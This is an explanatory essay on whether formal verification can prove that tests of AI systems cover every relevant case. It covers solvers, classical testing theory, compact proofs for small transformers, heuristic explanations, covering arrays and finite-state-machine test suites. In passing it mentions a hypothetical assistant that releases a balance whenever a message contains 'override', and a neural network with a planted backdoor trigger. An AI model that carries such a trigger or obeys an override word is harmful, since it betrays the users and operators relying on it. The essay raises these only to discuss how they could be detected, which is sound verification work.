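# Can formal verification certify that tests of an AI system cover every relevant case?

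## What would it mean for tests to cover every relevant case?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Developers of AI systems rely heavily on it. They collect questions, images or driving scenes, run the system on them and report how it did. In formal verification, an engineer proves mathematically that a model of the program satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. *Formal methods + AI*, an article by Galois, a company that does formal verification, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who asked in 1949 how anyone could make sure that a routine is right.

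People who read a test report mostly care how the system will behave on inputs that nobody tried, so they have reason to ask whether a proof can show that the tests cover every relevant case. A small example will introduce the vocabulary.

### Eight cases, and then free text

Suppose a bank's automated assistant may reveal an account balance only if the caller has passed an identity check and either the account is not frozen or a supervisor has approved the request. The decision depends on three yes/no facts: a (identity confirmed), b (account frozen) and c (supervisor approved). The rule is a ∧ (¬b ∨ c), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Three facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and a tester can try all eight in a second. If the assistant responds correctly to each combination, behaves the same way every time and bases its response only on these three facts, the eight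 tests show that it always follows the rule.

The eight inputs, together with a way of judging each response, form a *test suite*. The *oracle* is whatever judges the responses, which here is a formula but could be a person or another program. A *property* is a precise statement that the system's behaviour either satisfies or violates, such as "The assistant reveals the balance exactly when the rule allows it". The *specification* is the set of properties that the bank requires. The *relevant cases* are the inputs that the bank wants its claim to cover, and R is the set of them.

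Suppose the programmer types "a and not b or c". Most programming languages bind "and" more tightly than "or", so the machine computes (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ c, and a supervisor's approval releases the balance even to a caller who never proved who they were. The faulty program departs from the rule in two of the eight cases, those where a is false and c is true, so a tester who tried only the other six would see every test pass.

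A SAT (satisfiability) solver finds this mistake without running the assistant. It takes a formula over true/false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. The engineer writes the program's logic as a formula and uses the solver to look for values of a, b and c on which the program and the rule disagree. For the faulty version, the solver returns a counterexample, such as a and b false and c true. For the corrected version, it reports that no such values exist, which proves that the program follows the rule in all eight cases. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can also handle formulas that include, for example, arithmetic on whole or real numbers, so it can sometimes settle a question about infinitely many inputs without listing them.

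In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson describe how engineers can use both testing and proof to verify machine learning models. Engineers turn the requirements into tests and mathematical properties. They run the tests and check whether these covered the input domain sufficiently. They also try to prove the properties, which typically yields a counterexample when a property fails. Ashmore et al. say that a proof provides "irrefutable evidence", which is fair as long as that evidence is understood to concern the properties as written.

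If one input becomes free text, the assistant has to work out whether a message contains a supervisor's approval, instead of receiving c as a yes or a no. Even if every message is exactly 200 characters long and there are only 100 possible characters, there are 10^400 possible messages. The rule is written exactly as before, but the tester now has to choose which messages to test. "Approved" clearly counts as approval. It is less clear whether "I suppose that's fine", "my supervisor would approve this", or an approval pasted in from last month should count.

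Exhaustively testing even a simple program could take months or years, according to *Software Testing*, a chapter in SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering. Practitioners therefore treat the complete set of tests as infinite and run a subset. Galois contrasts a model that has ten discrete inputs with a language model, and asks what a representative set of inputs would be when a user can type any question or statement and the order of what came before also matters.

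### Two claims that share a sentence

"Our tests cover every relevant case" can be a claim about inputs or a claim about systems, and the difference matters a good deal.

As a claim about inputs it is *case coverage*. The tester sorts the relevant cases into classes, and the suite covers them if every class contains at least one tested case. Write t₁, …, tₙ for the tested inputs and x ~ t for "x belongs to the same class as t". Case coverage holds when

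there is no x such that R(x) ∧ ¬(x ~ t₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬(x ~ tₙ).

The tests cover every relevant case if each one belongs to the same class as at least one test. Checking this is a satisfiability query. If the tester can express the relevant cases R and the classes in a decidable language that a solver accepts, the solver will, given enough time, either find a relevant case that the tests miss or prove that there is none. The bank might sort messages by language (English or Spanish), sender (supervisor or not) and content (grants approval, refuses it or does neither). This makes 12 classes, so the bank would need 12 tests, one for each class.

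That formula doesn't include the system under test, so the bank could establish case coverage before anyone had built the assistant. It could also do so with very little effort, by putting all messages into a single class and running one test.

As a claim about systems, the sentence means that the test suite is *complete*. Let F be a *fault domain*, the class of possible systems that the tester is prepared to consider, and let OK(S, x) mean that system S responds to input x as the specification requires. A suite T is complete for F when

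for every S in F: if OK(S, t) for all t in T, then OK(S, x) for all x in R.

The textbook chapter *Test Data Generation* calls a version of this a "logical requirement": any program that runs successfully on the chosen subset runs successfully on the whole input space. Letting F include any program is very demanding, because if the suite omits even one input u, some program behaves correctly everywhere except at u, and it passes every test while violating the specification. Without a restriction on F, the only complete suite is the one containing all of R. Smaller complete suites exist only where the tester already knows something about the system, such as an upper limit on the number of its internal states.

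Neither claim implies the other. The bank's 12 messages may cover all 12 classes and still miss a flaw that makes the assistant release the balance whenever a message contains the word "override", because none of the 12 contains it. Conversely, if every system in F takes c from a yes/no field and ignores the text, the original eight tests are complete for F even though they leave most message classes untested.

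### What joins them

The "override" flaw escapes because the assistant treats two messages in the same class differently. What the bank needs is *uniformity*: within each class, the system either meets the specification on every case or violates it on every case. As a formula,

for all x and y in R: if x ~ y, then OK(S, x) if and only if OK(S, y).

Given case coverage and uniformity, if a system passes its tests, the property holds on all of R. By case coverage, any relevant case x shares a class with some tested input t. The system passed its tests, so OK(S, t), and by uniformity, OK(S, x). By the same reasoning, a suite that achieves case coverage is complete for the fault domain consisting of all systems that are uniform on those classes.

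However, uniformity is itself a claim about how one particular system behaves on every relevant case, tested or not, which is the kind of claim formal verification exists to prove. Once the system has passed a suite with case coverage, proving uniformity is logically the same task as proving that the property holds on all of R. Uniformity then implies the property, as just shown. Conversely, if the property holds on all of R, every class consists entirely of successes, so uniformity is automatically true. The textbook chapter *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007) concludes that proving a suite adequate to ensure correctness is as difficult as proving the program correct, so testing that was adequate in this sense would require establishing correctness "without any testing at all".

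The tests can still be useful. Sometimes a general fact about how a system works establishes uniformity with little work. For example, if an engineer can see from the code that the assistant copies c from a signed field and discards the message, then the message's wording cannot change the response, and one test per combination of facts is enough.

For numerical systems the usual candidate is smoothness, which Galois describe as the degree to which similar inputs yield similar outputs. Their example is y = 2x, where inputs of 2 and 2.1 give 4 and 4.2, and any input in between gives an output in between. Ruling out a spike between the two results requires knowing something about the function beyond the results themselves. Suppose an engineer knows that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input, and a test gives an output that is a margin m below some safety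 limit. Then every input within m/L of the tested one is safe. For y = 2x, L is 2, so if the limit is 5, a test at x = 2 leaves a margin of 1 and shows that every x between 1.5 and 2.5 is safe.

Neural networks tend to be bad at treating similar inputs alike. Galois describes a network that labels a picture of a dog an ostrich after noise too faint for a person to notice is added. It concludes that no amount of testing could show that an ordinary image classifier in a car will never mistake a stop sign for a tree. That seems right about testing alone. A proof that the output stays the same within some distance of a given image would be a different kind of evidence, because it would show that a test on that image covers every image within that distance.

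### The classical results

Computer scientists worked most of this out for ordinary programs in the 1970s. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a computer at his university that was specified to multiply any two 27-bit integers correctly. There are 2^54 such multiplications, or about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones they would use.

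Dijkstra argued that a tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can only sample, and that a sample may miss whole classes of multiplications that are "in some sense" critical. He proposed using the multiplier's internal structure in the argument for its correctness. The essay's best-known remark, that program testing can reveal bugs but "never" show "their absence", is a corollary of this argument. The remark holds for black boxes with far more inputs than anyone can try, but it is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester who tries every member of a finite input set has proved the function correct, as with the bank's eight cases.

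Five years later Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict it: properly structured tests *can* demonstrate the absence of errors. They define "properly structured" in terms of a test criterion, a rule such as "execute every statement at least once" that many different test sets might satisfy. A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the criterion or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set satisfying the criterion exposes it. Suppose a program passes one test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion, but still contains an error. Because the criterion is valid, some satisfying test set exposes the error. Because it is reliable, the program must then fail every satisfying test set, including the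 one it passed. This is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

Validity and reliability correspond closely to properties of the bank's classes. The criterion "at least one test from each class" is valid if the classes together contain every relevant case, because a tester could then pick any case that fails. It is reliable if the system is uniform on each class, because it then makes no difference which member the tester picks.

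Goodenough and Gerhart made clear that using the theorem in practice depends on showing that a test is reliable, and they gave examples of why executing every statement in a program, or even every path through it, is usually not enough. For example, a programmer writing a one-line program to double its input might type x * x instead of x + x. The program has one statement and one path, so any single test executes all of it. Yet the test x = 2 returns 4 and passes, while the test x = 3 returns 9 and fails.

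Under these definitions, a criterion that is not valid for a faulty program is automatically reliable, because no test set that satisfies it exposes the fault and so all of them pass. For example, "test only x = 2" is reliable for the doubling program but useless because it misses the fault. In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) refined the theory with the concept of a revealing subdomain, a class of inputs on which the program either always succeeds or always fails. This is the same property as uniformity, under an older name, and testers have found such classes hard to find in practice.

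Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no procedure can find a reliable set of tests for every program. He used "reliable" in a stronger sense, for a set of tests that reveals an error whenever the program has one, so a program that passes such a set is correct. The difficulty is only in finding a reliable set, since a small one always exists. One failing input is enough for a faulty program, and any set is enough for a correct one.

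No general procedure can produce a finite reliable test set for every program, meaning a set of tests that the program passes only if it meets its specification. For any program M, we can build a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If the specification says the output should always be 0, the second program meets it exactly when M never stops. Running a finite reliable test set on the second program would therefore show whether M ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide that.

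Howden's result rules out a single method that works for every program over unlimited inputs. It doesn't rule out methods for a restricted class of programs, or for a system that accepts only finitely many inputs, where the obstacle is the amount of testing required. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow noted that the general problem has no solution and restricted his method to control structures that a finite-state machine can model.

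### What a coverage claim has to supply

Anyone who claims that passing tests settle the untested cases therefore owes four things.

- A definition of R. Galois describe a model of human glucose regulation that uses only data from an insulin pump and a glucose monitor. A tester might assume that tests across the entire sensor range cover the real world, but the readings also carry hidden traces of meals, exercise and hormones. If R is a set of sensor readings, those differences are not in it.

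- An oracle. In the bank's first version a formula does the judging. For the message "I suppose that's fine" somebody has to decide whether it counts as approval. In image recognition the difficulty is worse, because nobody knows how to write down the relation between pixel values that makes a picture a picture of a stop sign.

- A reason to generalise from tested to untested cases. This may be a proof of uniformity, a bound on how fast the output can change, or a justified restriction on the fault domain. A large number of passed tests is not a substitute, as the multiplier shows.

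- A check that the suite meets its own criterion. Once somebody has fixed R and the classes in a precise form, this is often the easiest item to automate, by counting or with a solver. In practice, according to *Test Case Selection and Adequacy*, testers settle for criteria that expose inadequate suites: if a specification treats two cases differently and no test checks that the program does too, the suite has a gap. A suite with no such gap has passed a check on the tests, and the program may still be wrong.

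## When can every case be checked one by one?

When R is finite, running the system on every member proves the result without any assumption about uniformity, as with the bank's eight cases. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives such a proof for a small neural network in two parts. The first is a few lines of code that run the network on each possible input and count the right answers, plus an easy argument that the count gives the true accuracy. The second is the record of running the code, which makes up nearly all of the proof's length.

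Even an exhaustive record can mislead if the system doesn't behave the same way every time or if the oracle misjudged some answers.

Checking every case quickly becomes impractical as a network reads more numbers. A network that reads four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. If a computer checks them all in a minute, each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64, so five numbers take about an hour, six nearly three days, seven about six months and eight about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle at most one more number in the same time.

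Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts, which somebody could conceivably run. A 20-token prompt is only about a sentence long, but there are 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93, of them, which is too many to run. Inputs that vary continuously can't even be put in a finite list.

### Proving it with fewer cases

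A proof doesn't have to treat every input separately if someone understands why the system gets whole groups of inputs right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. The network's task, Max-of-K, was to read K numbers and output the largest, which is simple enough to check by brute force as well.

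They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on the task with K = 4, each from a different random start. Each had one layer, one attention head, an internal width of 32 and a vocabulary of the 64 numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the 16.8 million inputs correctly. An attention head gives each number in the input a weight and blends the numbers' contributions in proportion to those weights. These heads had learned to give a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and to copy whatever they attended to. Since the largest number gets most of the weight, the network usually outputs it.

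For each proof, people show once, on paper, that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights. A computer then runs that calculation on the weights of a particular network. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation this takes, and doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network to find the proof.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, one they call cubic, and 100 variants of a shorter kind they call sub-cubic. The cubic proof uses the fact that the attention head blends information from the numbers in the input. In the input 5, 9, 40, 12, the largest number is 40, and the last number, 12, has a special role because the network answers from the last position. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 5s and 9s can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So if the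 network is right on inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, in their worst order, it must be right on 5, 9, 40, 12 too. The proof therefore only has to check about 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. Most of the remaining reduction in computation comes from calculating shared quantities once and reusing them.

Checking every combination of three numbers would take too much computation for the sub-cubic proofs. Instead, they group all the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume that the network always receives the worst of them.

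| Proof | Operations per network | Accuracy it guarantees (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic, best variant | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

In the terms of the bank example, the cubic proof shows from the weights that the network succeeds on every member of certain classes, so nobody has to assume that those classes are uniform. It can't do this for every class, and on average it leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproven, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. The networks get the rest of those 790,000 right, but the proof is too coarse to show it.

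The advantage over brute force grows with K. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer inputs, and the cubic proof guaranteed 94.1% accuracy for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force for twenty would take about 2^148 operations, which they put at 2^70 times the cost of training GPT-3. (Gross gave a much lower figure in conversation with Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, where he compared it to the training time of GPT-4. The paper must be nearer the truth, since there are 64^20, or about 10^36, inputs to run.)

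A guarantee of 88.4% accuracy is much weaker than a guarantee that no relevant case fails. Filan pointed out to Gross that someone worried about rare disasters cares little about the average. Gross replied that the same method can target other claims, including that no bad input exists, because it already bounds the worst result within each group before adding the groups up. He conceded that the bounds might be much worse. I think that concession matters more than the reply, because even one group that the proof can't settle leaves a claim about every case unproven.

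### Why noise loosens the bound

A short proof bounds each part of the network separately, using its worst case. Suppose the margin by which a network gets an answer right is f + g, where f and g both depend on an input number y that is either 1 or 2. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is 0, and when y is 2, the values are swapped. The margin is always 10, but a short proof adds the lowest values of f and g, both 0, and so shows only that the margin is at least 0.

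Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by moving the predictable part of g to f before taking the two minimums. In the example, this gives f + g = 10 for both values of y and nothing is left over, so the bound is exact. Without this step, their guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%. It works because they knew which parts of the network varied with which inputs.

Noise is harder to handle because there is no such pattern to exploit. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. In the product, one pattern (larger numbers get more attention) is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and what remains hardly affects the answers. Multiplying the matrices out would confirm this, but it takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. A faster method is to bound the leftover part of each matrix and assume that the leftovers combine in the most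 harmful way possible. On the slides from Topos Institute, an exact calculation gives a leftover error of about 1.8, while the bound that takes the least computation gives about 97, which is large enough to make the accuracy guarantee worthless.

Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up the proofs. He was advising a project that aimed to fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. Another idea was to arrange a network's internal directions systematically, because checking that thousands of random directions barely overlap requires comparing every pair.

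Later work has mostly used compact proofs to measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them that way, and Gross said that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and turned into a way to measure explanations. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned group operations (a family of algebra problems) and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

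*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes on the fact that people had to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of features from one shared list. The proposed proof starts from what the crosscoder predicts and bounds how far the real network can stray from it, layer by layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + (new error at layer l),

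where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference in its input. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error could grow 59,000-fold. The experiments used small language models, chiefly one with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. For a whole model the bounds came out too loose to guarantee anything, though they did carry some information within single layers of one type. The target was also fairly modest: a low average error on the training dataset. Even a successful proof of that would cover the texts in the dataset and no others.

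### Dropping the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K study, drew a more pessimistic lesson from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, even those unrelated to why the network works, and each of these adds a worst-case error. Showing that such interactions cancel out means proving that they have no structure, which mathematicians generally find hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π.

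People expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, even without a proof, because they know of no reason for any other answer. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A *heuristic explanation* gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. ARC's heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimate is much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

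ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and seems always to output TRUE. Brute force would check all 2^8 = 256 cases. ARC measures, in bits, how surprising the result remains after an explanation. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have gone either way, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, and an OR of two random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. A closer look shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the last gate computes "X or not X", which is always TRUE. Noting all the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

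That final explanation happens to be a proof. The one before it isn't, and anyone who stopped there would have estimated that the circuit outputs TRUE 75% of the time, which is too low. An estimate can also be too high, for example if a network has a backdoor and behaves perfectly except on one input that someone planted. By relying on heuristic estimates, ARC gives up the guarantee that a proof provides. A correct proof that a network is at least 95% accurate stays correct whatever anyone discovers later, whereas a heuristic estimate may have to be revised when someone points out more structure, even if the reasoning contained no mistake. ARC hopes to make its estimates robust by searching thoroughly for structure while the network trains, so that the explanation can account for any backdoor.

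ARC's diagnosis seems right to me for networks that weren't trained with proof in mind, and the jump from 1.8 to 97 illustrates it well. It's less clear that the diagnosis applies to networks trained to be easy to prove things about. The alternative is also at an early stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers networks with random weights, and lists trained and adversarially chosen networks among its open problems. Handling either kind probably requires access to the training or selection process. An expected output is also an average, so even a good estimate of it wouldn't show whether some relevant case fails.

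### Covering every pair

Testers who can't run every case can still prove a weaker claim about coverage. In *combinatorial testing*, they describe each case by a list of factors, each with a few possible values, and choose tests so that every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. Such a test suite is called a *covering array* of strength t.

Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, use a cockpit with on/off buttons as their example. Ten buttons have 2^10 = 1,024 settings, yet six tests are enough to cover every pair of values. The following suite, in which 1 means on, uses a standard construction that they describe:

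| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In tests 2 to 6, each button is on exactly twice, and no two buttons are on in the same two tests. Any two buttons are both on in test 1. Since each is on in a different pair of later tests, some test has the first on and the second off, and another has the reverse. Together they are on in at most four of tests 2 to 6, so at least one of those five tests has both off, which completes the proof of pairwise coverage.

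The number of tests needed grows very slowly with the number of factors. N tests can cover all pairs for up to C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) yes/no factors, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Five tests can therefore cover up to 4 factors, six can cover 10 and twelve can cover 462.

Six tests can't cover every combination of three buttons, because any three buttons have eight combinations and each test covers only one of them. In the suite above, for example, no test has exactly two of A, B and C on.

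The bank's rule depends on three facts (a, identity confirmed; b, account frozen; c, supervisor approved), and four tests, such as 000, 011, 101 and 110, are enough for pairwise coverage. The faulty program from earlier goes wrong whenever a is false and c is true, so the test 011 exposes it. But suppose the programmer leaves out the supervisor and writes "a and not b". This program passes all four tests, because it departs from the rule only at 111, where it refuses a caller who should get the balance.

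A covering array of strength t is a complete test suite for a particular fault domain, namely systems in which every failure comes from some combination of at most t values that causes failure wherever it appears. Whether a given system belongs to that domain is an empirical question. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, states that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. Serra and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for this assumption from conventional software and hardware.

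Real systems also rule out some combinations. For example, a supervisor might be able to approve a request only when the account is frozen. Finding the smallest suite then becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of factors grows. SAT solvers become useful here. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) describes the usual encoding, which has one true/false variable for each value of each factor. The engineer writes the constraints as a formula and adds the values chosen so far for a test. The solver then determines whether any permitted case contains them. Programs that generate suites repeat this check as they fill in each test.

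The same query can check a finished suite. If a pair of values never appears in the suite, that is a gap only if the solver finds a permitted case containing the pair. An engineer can also put the whole suite into one formula. For ten buttons and six tests, the formula has 60 variables, one for each button in each test, and 180 requirements, because each of the 45 pairs of buttons has four combinations to cover. If the solver finds a solution for six tests and proves that none exists for five, six is the minimum.

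Researchers have tried covering arrays on AI systems in several ways. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes LV-CIT, which tests image classifiers on composite pictures that cover combinations of labels. *M3-Test* (2026) reports the most informative trial, because Wan and Wang also ran every case and could count what the arrays missed. They took 1,500 questions about pictures and distorted the picture in one of five ways (blur, for example) and the wording in one of five ways (such as swapping in look-alike characters), each at four strengths. That makes 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 joint conditions per question. They also included the undistorted questions and versions with only the picture or only the wording distorted, and collected 2.6 million responses in total from four models.

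The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of distortions on 26–29% of the questions they had passed under each distortion alone, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests. One model correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained look-alike characters, but said "Brown" when both distortions were present. It had passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength.

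A pairwise covering array for these four factors needs 25 tests. Arrays of that size found 53–57% of the affected questions, fewer than the 65–68% that Wan and Wang found by running the strongest distortions first. An order based on which conditions had made other models fail found about 80%. The arrays covered every pair of values, so they would have found any failure that one or two values always caused. At least 43% of the affected questions must therefore have failed only under particular combinations of three or four values, which contradicts the assumption that these models' failures involve only a couple of factors.

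Even testing every case did not give fully repeatable results. Wan and Wang set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, which should make the answers repeatable. But when they reran the cases that the Qwen models had failed, the models failed only about 90% of them again. The models also failed 0.3–0.6% of a matched set of cases they had previously passed.

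## Which finite test suites have been proved complete?

A covering array treats each case as one input with a few settings. Many systems also react to what happened earlier, so a tester has to choose sequences of inputs. Sequences can be any length, so nobody can run them all. A finite test suite can still be complete for such a system, even if the tester sees only inputs and outputs, as long as the system has no more than a stated number of internal states.

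This result concerns *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of finitely many states. Each input makes it produce an output and move to a next state (possibly the same one), and both depend only on the input and the current state. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example:

| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the bar |
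|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response; the turnstile unlocks | The bar stays shut; the turnstile remains locked |
| Unlocked | No response; the turnstile remains unlocked | The bar turns; the turnstile locks |

The table is the specification. A test is a sequence of inputs to a freshly reset turnstile, and the turnstile passes if every output matches the table. The tester wants to know whether a real turnstile would match the table on every possible sequence, a property called *conformance*. A coin never produces a visible response, so the tester can find out which state the turnstile is in only by pushing.

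### Three tests for a turnstile

If the tester knows that the turnstile has at most two states, three tests are enough:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Suppose a turnstile passes all three tests, and call its starting state A. Pushing the bar in A doesn't turn it, but pushing it after one coin does, so the coin must have moved the turnstile to a different state, B. The turnstile has at most two states, so A and B are its only states.

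We still need to find out where the other three moves lead. After a push in A, a second push doesn't turn the bar, so the turnstile is still in A. After a second coin, a push turns the bar, so the turnstile is still in B. After a coin and a push, another push doesn't turn the bar, so the turnstile has gone back to A. Every output and every next state now matches the table, so the turnstile conforms on sequences of any length.

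A faulty turnstile might store up to two coins, so that two coins let two people through. It passes all three tests because none of them includes two pushes after two coins. This doesn't contradict the proof, since the faulty turnstile has three states (no coins, one coin and two coins). The test "coin, coin, push, push" exposes the fault, because the bar turns on the second push when it should stay shut.

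### The W-method

The W-method is a general procedure for building complete finite test suites. Vasilevskii found it in 1973, and Chow published it independently in 1978. Its modern form has four steps.

1. Find a *state cover* P, a set of input sequences that between them reach every state of the specification. It includes the empty sequence, which reaches the starting state. For the turnstile, P contains the empty sequence and "coin".
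2. Find a *characterising set* W, a set of input sequences that tells the states apart. For any two states, at least one sequence in W must produce different outputs. For the turnstile, "push" is enough.
3. Decide on m, the largest number of states that the implementation might have. If the specification has n states, the number of extra states allowed is k = m − n.
4. Run every test that consists of a sequence from P, then any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, then a sequence from W.

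In the notation of *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), the suite is P · I^(≤k+1) · W, where I is the set of inputs. It is *m-complete*, meaning complete for the fault domain of all machines with at most m states.

For m = 2, the recipe gives the three turnstile tests above, once the tester drops any test that is just the beginning of a longer one. For m = 3, it gives six:

- push, push, push
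- push, coin, push
- coin, coin, coin, push
- coin, coin, push, push
- coin, push, coin, push
- coin, push, push, push

The fourth test catches the turnstile that stores two coins.

The general proof is similar to the one for two states. Suppose that no two states of the specification behave identically and that an implementation with at most n + k states passes. Applying W after each sequence in P shows that these sequences lead to n different states in the implementation, which leaves at most k others. Trying every input from the states reached so far must lead to at least one new state until none are left, so sequences from P followed by at most k inputs reach every state.

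The tests then try every possible move by adding one more input. Each move leads to a state that the tests also reach by another sequence, consisting of a sequence from P followed by at most k inputs. The implementation is in the same state after both sequences, so W produces the same outputs after both. Because the implementation passed, W must also produce the same outputs in the specification, so the specification is in the same state after both sequences too. The implementation therefore matches the specification after every move, however long the sequence.

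Chow himself used the method to look for mistakes in a design. He generated tests from the design, and a person compared the results with an informal description of what the system should do. His example was a program that prints the comments in a piece of text, where a comment begins with /* and ends with */. The design had four states and three kinds of input: a slash, an asterisk, or anything else. If we assume that the correct design also has at most four states, the method gives 18 tests, none longer than five characters.

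He also showed why it isn't enough to execute every transition of a machine at least once. Doing so catches every wrong output but can miss a move to the wrong state. For instance, the test "push, coin, coin, push" uses all four transitions of the turnstile, but a turnstile that stays unlocked after letting someone through would pass it. The mistake shows only if somebody pushes again.

*Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) offers two methods for testing a single requirement rather than full conformance. The first catches every implementation that violates the requirement, often with far fewer tests than checking full conformance would take, but an implementation that satisfies the requirement can still fail a test. The second avoids these false alarms but usually needs more tests than checking full conformance.

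### What each extra state costs

For a fixed number of extra states, the suite grows only polynomially with the size of the specification. But each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. Vaandrager and Melse mention a TCP server (the part of an operating system that manages internet connections) whose model has 55 states and 13 inputs. The table compares the server with the turnstile. The server's figures are minimums because each sequence may need several endings from W.

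| Extra states allowed | Tests for the turnstile | Tests for the TCP server (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 661 |
| 1 | 6 | 8,593 |
| 2 | 12 | 111,709 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 91 trillion |

Much therefore depends on m, and Chow wrote that "human judgment" has to supply it. Tests can't establish m. If the longest test in a suite has N inputs, a machine that counts its inputs could follow the specification for the first N, then deviate from it, and still pass every test. Longer tests would still miss a machine that deviates later.

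In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could tell apart from it (quoted in Fields 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*). As Fields puts it, finite observations can place a lower bound on the number of states but never an upper bound. In the two-state proof above, the tests established that the turnstile had at least two states, but the tester had to know from elsewhere that it had no more. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, which seems fair.

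### Many extra states, but close by

Hennie noticed the exponential growth in 1964 and wrote that further work was needed before tests could be practical when "the number of states may increase appreciably". Vaandrager and Melse address this problem by changing the fault domain while keeping the tests the same. They limit how far away the extra states are instead of limiting their number, as Chow did.

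Let A be a set of input sequences, usually a state cover of the specification. The new fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k inputs. It also contains every machine in which two sequences from A lead to states that behave identically, since the tests expose such machines anyway. Vaandrager and Melse call a suite *k-A-complete* if it is complete for this domain, and they prove that W-method suites are k-A-complete.

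For the TCP server with k = 2, Chow's theorem covers implementations with up to 57 states. The new theorem uses the same tests and covers implementations with up to 9,309 states, provided every state is within two inputs of a state that A reaches.

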